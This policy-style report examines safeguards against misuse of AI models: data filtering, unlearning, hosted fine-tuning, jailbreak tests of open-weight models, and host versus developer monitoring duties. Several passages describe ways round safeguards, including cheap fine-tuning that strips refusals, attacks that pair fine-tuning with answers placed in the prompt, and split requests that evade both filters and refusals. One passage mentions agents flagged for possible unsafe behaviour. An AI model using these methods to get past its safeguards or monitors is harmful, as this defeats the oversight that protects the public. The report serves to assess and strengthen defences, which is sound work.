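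The researchers tested the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Someone could score 46 per cent on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

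O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Even so, the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The harmless stand-in they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous equivalent might be much harder to assemble.

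Removing whole documents also removes a lot of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the ratio was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the leading models are far larger than any in the experiment.

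Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so removing knowledge of a subject need not make a model worse at recognising which questions to refuse. Filtering out toxic language has been less successful, and models trained on cleaner text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. If they are right, filtering protects better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because much of the skill needed to write an exploit is ordinary programming.

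Removing data from training also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person could also search for them, so the model may add little. This seems less reassuring for a model that can combine many papers into a plan.

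### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. A common method, RMU, alters the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays much the same. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects the activity that harmful material produces. When O'Brien and colleagues only asked the models questions, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering the training data. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which contained no biological threat material, quickly undid circuit breaking and had no effect on the models trained on filtered data.

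In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved this kind of suppression into pretraining. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much fine-tuning their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

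| Method | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) | Compared with removing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 | 1 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 times |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 | 2.2 times |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The protection is still thin in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. After a longer attack, the suppressed model did no worse on medical exam questions than one trained with token removal. These token counts are not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured correct answers to hard questions rather than how well a model predicts text. Both experiments suggest that safeguards are more durable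 when developers add them during pretraining than afterwards.

### Flexibility and reach

Guardrails outside the model are much easier to change than safeguards inside it. A developer can replace a classifier within days, but if it discovers that a dangerous topic slipped through its training data filter, it has to make the model unlearn the topic, with the weaknesses described above, or train a new model. A service can also apply a filter to one customer and lift it for another, while everyone who uses the same weights gets a model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

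O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to recover some of that flexibility. The developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model, put it in a separate database, and let only trusted users' sessions search it. A vaccine researcher would get the missing information in the conversation. This turns the main weakness of data removal into a form of trusted access. However, reading about a subject may not make a model as skilled in it as training would.

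Model-level safeguards are strongest where platform guardrails did worst. Nobody can turn them off from a settings page, so they meet the third of the six tests for a guardrail, at least on a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning. They also meet the fifth test, because they go wherever the weights go. They don't require storing conversations or scanning each request, and they keep working if a host's filter goes down. How much these advantages matter depends on what an attacker can do to the weights.

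### A hosted model that customers can fine-tune

When a host offers fine-tuning, the customer supplies training data and gets access to the adapted model, but the weights stay on the host's machines. The host can therefore still filter prompts and answers. It can also inspect the training data, limit the amount of training, and test the adapted model.

The host needs these controls even for honest customers. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with minimal loss of ability. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Screening the training data doesn't solve this, because the data is harmless. Hossain and colleagues also cite several studies in which malicious training data passed a service's screening. The adapted model needs a new safety test before anyone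 uses it.

Hardening techniques look more useful here than they do for open-weight models, because the host's limits on training make them more effective. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, roughly what might get past a careful host. One technique, tuned against this attack, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. With a full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82.

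Data removal should also work well on such a service. To restore the missing knowledge, a customer would have to upload a large amount of material on pathogens, which the host could notice more easily than a few examples that discourage refusal. But fine-tuning changes the model's activations, which could create a problem for classifiers that read them, such as Anthropic's linear probes. The developer would need to check that the probe still works on each adapted model.

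### An open-weight model on a host without filters

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, reports tests of a Chinese model with no added filters. CAISI staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

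CAISI tested the American models with their outside classifiers on, because that is how the public gets them. It therefore compared GLM-5.2 alone with complete systems, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from better refusal training. CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

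Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, did no better on cyber requests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares the model on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the model on another company's host, which had no filter. The audit also switched off the model's reasoning on the second host, so any difference in results cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

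Removing a model's refusals takes little time or money. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers estimated that an expert could cut an earlier model's refusals on standard tests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent with about ten hours' work and less than $500 of computing. The modified version of that model, Kimi K2.5, kept nearly all its abilities. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point concludes that people can probably strip the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible.

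Some open-weight models refuse more malicious requests than they used to. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. GLM-5.2 did far better on a similar test, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure in 2026 shows that progress is uneven. UK AISI has said such differences usually depend on how much effort a company puts into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Refusals that withstand jailbreak prompts deter people who lack the skill to modify a model.

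For now, the best argument for tolerating unfiltered open-weight models is that they are less capable. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But it completed an attack on a small, undefended simulated company network in one of ten attempts. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that 14 models in an earlier UK test gave little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with guardrails.

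That margin doesn't last long. GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The Decoder reports that UK AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become freely available without comparable safeguards. If an open-weight model crosses a capability threshold, refusal training won't be enough to make its release safe. Data removal is the most promising model-level option for biology, but nobody has shown that it works at that level of capability.

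### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use them like those of an open-weight model. The stolen copy comes without classifiers, and the developer cannot fix it or monitor its use. A thief who took Claude Fable 5's weights would have the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The only remaining safeguard would be the model's refusal training, and the *TamperBench* results suggest that this would not last long.

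A group able to steal a leading model's weights can probably also afford to fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning on an open-weight model almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more. Data removal would still hinder criminals who bought a stolen copy and lacked suitable training material. It would do less against a state weapons programme, whose specialists could supply the material.

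Keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database, as proposed, would also keep it from someone who stole only the weights. But a developer that sells advanced biology help has a commercial reason to train the knowledge into the model, and one that sells coding help can hardly avoid teaching its model about software flaws. For these models, the main protection against theft is the security around the weights, which the frameworks require separately.

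### A mathematical limit on outside filters

Some researchers argue that outside filters have a limit that no engineering can remove. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models and some sources of harmful prompts, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof applies to filters whose builders can send the model test prompts but cannot use its weights.

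The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that no shortcut can reduce. Two further theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, a broad mathematical definition of practical computation. They make the weaker assumptions that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and public-key encryption exist, but they also require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

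Checking answers as well as prompts doesn't remove the limit. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The result again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

These theorems rule out a general recipe for building an efficient and reliable outside filter for every possible model. They don't show that no such filter exists for Claude or GPT-6. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason to distrust any claim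 that a filter is perfect, but the frameworks don't require perfection, and only testing can show how often a particular filter fails.

Practical systems also differ from the ones in the theorems. The main result doesn't cover a filter that uses as much computation as the model, as a slow offline monitor could, or a probe that reads the model's activations. The theorem about answers assumes that the filter can't directly consult the standard of harm, but specialists can list much of what a person needs to make a known weapon. That theorem seems more relevant to novel threats, where even an expert might not recognise a dangerous answer.

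Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. But their theorems do not prove that safeguards inside the model work, and the experiments on refusal training show that such safeguards can fail badly.

### Whether two layers fail together

If neither kind of safeguard is reliable, a developer can use both and hope that one catches what the other misses. The chance that both miss an attack is

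P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(model fails to refuse, given that the filter missed).

If each of two layers misses 5 per cent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. But if 4 per cent of attacks use a method that defeats both layers, and each layer independently misses about 1 per cent of the rest, then each still misses about 5 per cent overall, while about 4 per cent get past both. That is 16 times as many as when the failures are unrelated. An attacker who knows the method can get past both layers every time.

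Filters and refusals are likely to fail in related ways because both often depend on recognising a harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused requests that stated a harmful purpose but helped with exploit tasks that didn't, and a content filter that looks for violent language would probably make the same mistake. Split misuse can defeat both layers for the same reason. Data removal doesn't depend on recognising a purpose, so its failures should have less in common with a filter's.

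When Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers, the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier missed about one in four of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Without a test of the classifiers alone, these results can't show whether attacks that beat refusal training were also more likely to beat the classifiers. If the input classifier missed far fewer than one in seven attacks overall, that would suggest they were.

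O'Brien and colleagues tested two model-level safeguards separately and together. Data removal held up under fine-tuning but failed when the prompt contained the answer, while circuit breaking failed under fine-tuning but held up when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both safeguards resisted several single attacks better than models with either one alone, which is good evidence that safeguards with different weaknesses can compensate for each other. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the information in the prompt.

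An attacker needs control of the weights to carry out that combined attack in full. A company that hosts a model can refuse or restrict fine-tuning and screen users' prompts. Someone with a downloaded or stolen copy can fine-tune and prompt the model without these controls.

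## Who runs and checks the safeguards when developer and host differ

A company that hosts a model can screen prompts, restrict fine-tuning and close accounts, but it may not be the company that trained the model or promised to make it safe. On Bedrock, AWS serves Amazon's own Nova models, other developers' closed models, such as Claude, and open-weight models whose developers play no part in running the service. The table shows who is responsible for what in each case, with Claude on Microsoft Foundry for comparison.

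| Model and platform | Who runs the guardrails | Whose staff can read flagged conversations | Who can suspend the customer | Who reports on the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova on Bedrock | AWS | No routine review | AWS | Amazon |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock, standard terms | AWS, with Anthropic's classifiers | AWS's | AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | AWS, with Anthropic's classifiers | The customer's | AWS | Anthropic |
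| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock | AWS | No routine review | AWS | OpenAI, for the weights only |

AWS may run automated abuse detection on any model on Bedrock. If it finds a possible violation, it can email the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't reply. AWS does not say that it stores conversations for abuse detection on Nova or OpenAI's open-weight models, so its staff would normally have no conversations to read. The exception is child sexual abuse material. AWS may store and examine a suspected image and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, regardless of who trained the model.

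The choice of platform can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the host processes customers' data on Bedrock and on the Google-managed service. It says Anthropic processes the data on Foundry, on Claude Platform on AWS and on its own service on Google Cloud. Two customers could both buy Fable 5.2 through AWS, one on Bedrock and the other on Claude Platform on AWS, and have different companies watching for misuse.

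### How AWS took over the review of Claude traffic

Before Fable 5, Anthropic could not see what Bedrock customers typed or received. An earlier version of its *Service Specific Terms* said that its technology gave it no access to their content. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model launched in June 2026, customers had to choose a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By July, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* included a right to retain and review this traffic even when it came through a partner's platform.

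AWS has since taken over the review. Under the November 2026 terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff may review the Fable traffic that AWS keeps, and Anthropic receives none of it. The June setting still exists but no longer shares anything. AWS reviews the traffic because Anthropic requires it as a condition of access to the model.

Bedrock enforces the requirement through four retention settings, ranked from keeping nothing to sharing data with the developer. Each model has a minimum setting. Fable's minimum permits review by AWS, and if a customer has chosen a stricter setting, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Customers without an exemption therefore have to accept the monitoring to use the model. This design is safer than Google's Model Armor on its agent platform, which lets requests through when the screening service is down.

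However, AWS's retention terms allow its staff to review any Fable request without committing them to do so, while its page on abuse detection limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. Neither document sets a deadline for a review or commits AWS to telling Anthropic what it finds. Judging a flagged exchange about a virus takes specialist knowledge, and Anthropic is better placed to do it because it decided what its classifiers should block. If AWS's reviewers discover a new jailbreak, Anthropic can't train its classifiers against it until someone describes it to Anthropic. The two companies may well have a private agreement about this, but outsiders can't check it.

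### Google's rules for its own models and for others

Google Cloud monitors the strongest models from other companies more closely than most of its own models. The table summarises the rules in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Models | What Google may store | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Most Gemini models | Prompts linked to suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
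| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Customers with a master agreement, from human review only |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Projects for which the developer has approved zero retention |

Some customers sign a contract with Google, called a master agreement, in place of the standard online terms. When they use an ordinary Gemini model, Google by default logs no prompts for abuse monitoring, so it could not look back over a task that someone had split into harmless-looking requests. Google may consider those models too weak to need such monitoring, but it is judging its own products, and it applies stricter rules to Claude.

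In all three groups, Google can suspend a customer for severe or repeated abuse. For other companies' models, the customer must also accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which permits automated and human review of the stored conversations. The addendum also requires resellers, a weak point in customer vetting, to put equivalent terms in their own customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce those terms directly.

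In the addendum, Google promises 30 days' notice before it adds a model already on general sale to the stricter group. If a developer discovered after release that its model was more dangerous than expected, existing customers could use the model for another month without the extra monitoring, although the developer could still update its real-time classifiers.

Google Cloud and Anthropic also describe the handling of Fable 5 data differently. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's instruction may be left over from June, like the old setting on Bedrock. Until one of the companies corrects its documentation, customers can't be sure who may read their prompts.

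### When the customer may be the attacker

EFS moves the investigation from the host to the customer. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the host runs the automated detection and all the data stays in the host's environment. But the host's staff can't read the conversations.

If the attackers run the company, the alerts go to them. Even an honest company might keep quiet about an alert that its AI agent had broken into another firm's systems, because disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit. The other firm might then never find out.

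Anthropic's main answer is to limit who can use EFS. It confirms each organisation's eligibility, and applying doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. On Bedrock, AWS and the developer consider requests for zero retention separately for each account and model. A shell company that attackers had recently set up would probably not be approved, and without EFS, AWS could review its traffic.

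Anthropic's *Covered Models* further limits the temporary zero-retention arrangement for eligible customers waiting for EFS. The arrangement covers only the customer's own internal business applications, with exceptions for some products built on Claude. The real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. More generally, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation.

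These powers are useful only if Anthropic learns about the misuse. On Bedrock it receives neither the conversations nor the alerts. Anthropic's EFS announcement includes no rule for cases where the customer's staff ignore a flag or caused it themselves.

An escalation rule could preserve the privacy that customers asked for. An EFS alert contains no prompts or answers, so the host could receive a copy without seeing confidential material. The host could then ask questions if a serious alert stayed open for a week, or if one customer received far more alerts than similar businesses. OpenAI's planned system works partly like this, since OpenAI gets the category and severity of each alert.

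The gap is widest for customers with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Bedrock customers can join the Cyber Verification Program only if they have EFS. The Bedrock customers who face the fewest real-time blocks therefore also investigate their own alerts. Anthropic vets them before lifting any safeguards, so the arrangement depends heavily on accurate vetting.

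### Anthropic's clause on partners' platforms

The earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had an ASL-3 clause on partners with "a different set of safeguards". If a host's monitoring was weaker, Anthropic had to explain why the model was still well enough protected. The clause required a written explanation but not a test, and it could not bind the host, which had to agree to any duties in a separate contract.

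Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no section on partners' platforms. The nearest replacements are Anthropic's recommendation that a developer's safety argument cover all its product surfaces, its internal review of deployment partnerships, and its risk reports on the models it has deployed. These are at least as broad as the old clause but less specific. The old standard required Anthropic to address each criterion for a platform such as Bedrock. How closely Anthropic now examines a particular host depends more on what it decides to put in a risk report.

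Outside review of those reports isn't automatic. According to GovAI, version 3.0 required independent review of a report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. GovAI considers "highly capable" a very high bar. Even a thorough review might not include a visit to the host to see how its staff handle flags.

Hosts can check developers too, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. But Amazon was also Anthropic's investor and competitor, so it was not a neutral examiner. Testing the host would be just as useful. Anthropic could send Bedrock staged attacks and measure how many AWS flagged, how soon a person looked at them, and whether anyone suspended the account.

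### What Amazon tested on Nova Premier

When the host is also the developer, one company should be able to test the whole system. Amazon published such an evaluation for Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed the model against all three thresholds in Amazon's framework (weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) and concluded that it was safe for public release.

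Nova Premier scored 84 per cent on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, two points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gains were larger on laboratory procedures. Nova Premier scored 48 per cent on finding the error in a published protocol, compared with Nova Pro's 34 per cent, and 23 per cent on a harder test with open-ended answers, compared with 10 per cent.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts grade each response. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61 per cent false-negative rate, which implies about 72 such prompts in total. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

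Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. That is compatible with Amazon's decision to release the model, because answering questions accurately falls far short of enabling a non-expert to build and deploy a weapon. But it is a poor result for the safeguards. Krishna and colleagues don't specify whether Amazon's content filters were on during this test. If they were, the filters and the model's refusals together failed to stop most of the prompts that mattered. If they were off, the figure reflects refusal training alone, and the filters were not tested.

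The filters were certainly on for some of the cyber tests. Amazon gave the model 40 public hacking puzzles, and in one a content filter stopped it before it could write the final attack code. The model therefore failed that puzzle, and the failure counted as evidence of limited ability. Overall, the model showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more puzzles. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware and find unknown flaws, and they said that both the model's refusals and the content filters stopped them.

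METR reviewed the tests of automated research. It re-scored the model's work on six research tasks and found that each solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference version. It also read logs from simulations in which several copies of a model worked together. Automated judges had flagged 32.2 per cent of Nova Premier's agents in those simulations for possible unsafe behaviour, compared with 17.4 per cent of Nova Pro's, although Amazon found on review that none had crossed a threshold. METR agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated research. But because filters had been active during the simulations, it advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them, in case the safeguards had hidden what the model could do.

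METR's advice applies to the whole evaluation. Amazon's framework tests a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, but this evaluation partly combined the two tests. Because the evaluation found Nova Premier to be below every threshold, Amazon did not have to show that its filters could protect a model above one.

### What Microsoft has reported

Microsoft has described its process in more detail than its results. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a central red team, independent of the product teams, attacks the company's highest-risk models before release. Qualified outside experts also help, as appropriate, to evaluate the capabilities its framework tracks.

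Microsoft's open red-teaming tool, PyRIT, can use content filters to score a model's answers automatically, which saves a lot of work when the harm is hateful or violent language. But if a filter mistakenly rates a calm, scientific answer about a pathogen as safe, a test that relies on the filter's score will record a pass. Microsoft also uses language models as judges and compares their ratings with people's, which should catch some of these errors.

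A more recent summary from Microsoft covers its work in 2025 and 2026. The company has rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, to put the duties of developers and deployers in separate chapters. The new deployer chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses itself, not the models it hosts for customers, so it doesn't resolve how developer and host divide responsibility. The summary mentions wider coverage by safety classifiers but gives no test results against a capability threshold.

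Neither company's report shows how often a general content filter stops help with a threshold capability. Either company could measure this with little effort by running the same expert-written prompts through a model with no filter, with the default filter, and with the weakest filter an ordinary customer can choose. Comparing the results would show what the filter adds, which is missing from the Nova Premier evaluation.

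### Whom the laws cover

The main laws on frontier AI place their duties on developers. The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A cloud company that offers Claude as Anthropic's product is not the provider of Claude, but it could become a provider by modifying the model heavily. The European Commission's guidelines suggest setting the threshold for such a modification at one third of the computation used to train the original model. Microsoft probably took the same figure in its own framework from these guidelines.

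California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides publishing and following a framework, these companies must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law covers a host that only distributes a model, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft are covered only for the frontier models they train themselves.

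When Claude runs on Bedrock, Anthropic has to report critical incidents, but AWS holds the conversations that might reveal them. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does little good if the host never tells the developer. The companies can solve this with a contract that requires AWS to notify Anthropic promptly, and a regulator could ask to see that requirement.

Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and it uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic's internal review of deployment partnerships is part of the voluntary policy, so ending these reviews would break a public promise but not necessarily the law.

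The gap is largest for open-weight models. Their developer may have legal duties when it releases the weights, but it runs nothing on the host's servers and sees none of the traffic. The host could block requests, keep records and suspend customers, but none of the three laws requires it to do so merely because the model has crossed a capability threshold. An attacker can avoid the host by downloading the weights, which weakens the case for regulating hosts. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and many people who could not run one at home can rent access through a host.

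US law on child sexual abuse material shows that a duty on hosts is workable. It requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it, regardless of who trained the model that received or produced it. A similar rule for dangerous capabilities would be harder to write, because a weapons question can look like ordinary science, and a badly drafted rule would overwhelm the authorities with reports about students and researchers. A narrower rule could apply only to hosts that sell access to a model that has passed a capability threshold. It could require them to run safeguards at least as strong as the developer's or, for an open-weight model, safeguards that an independent tester has approved.
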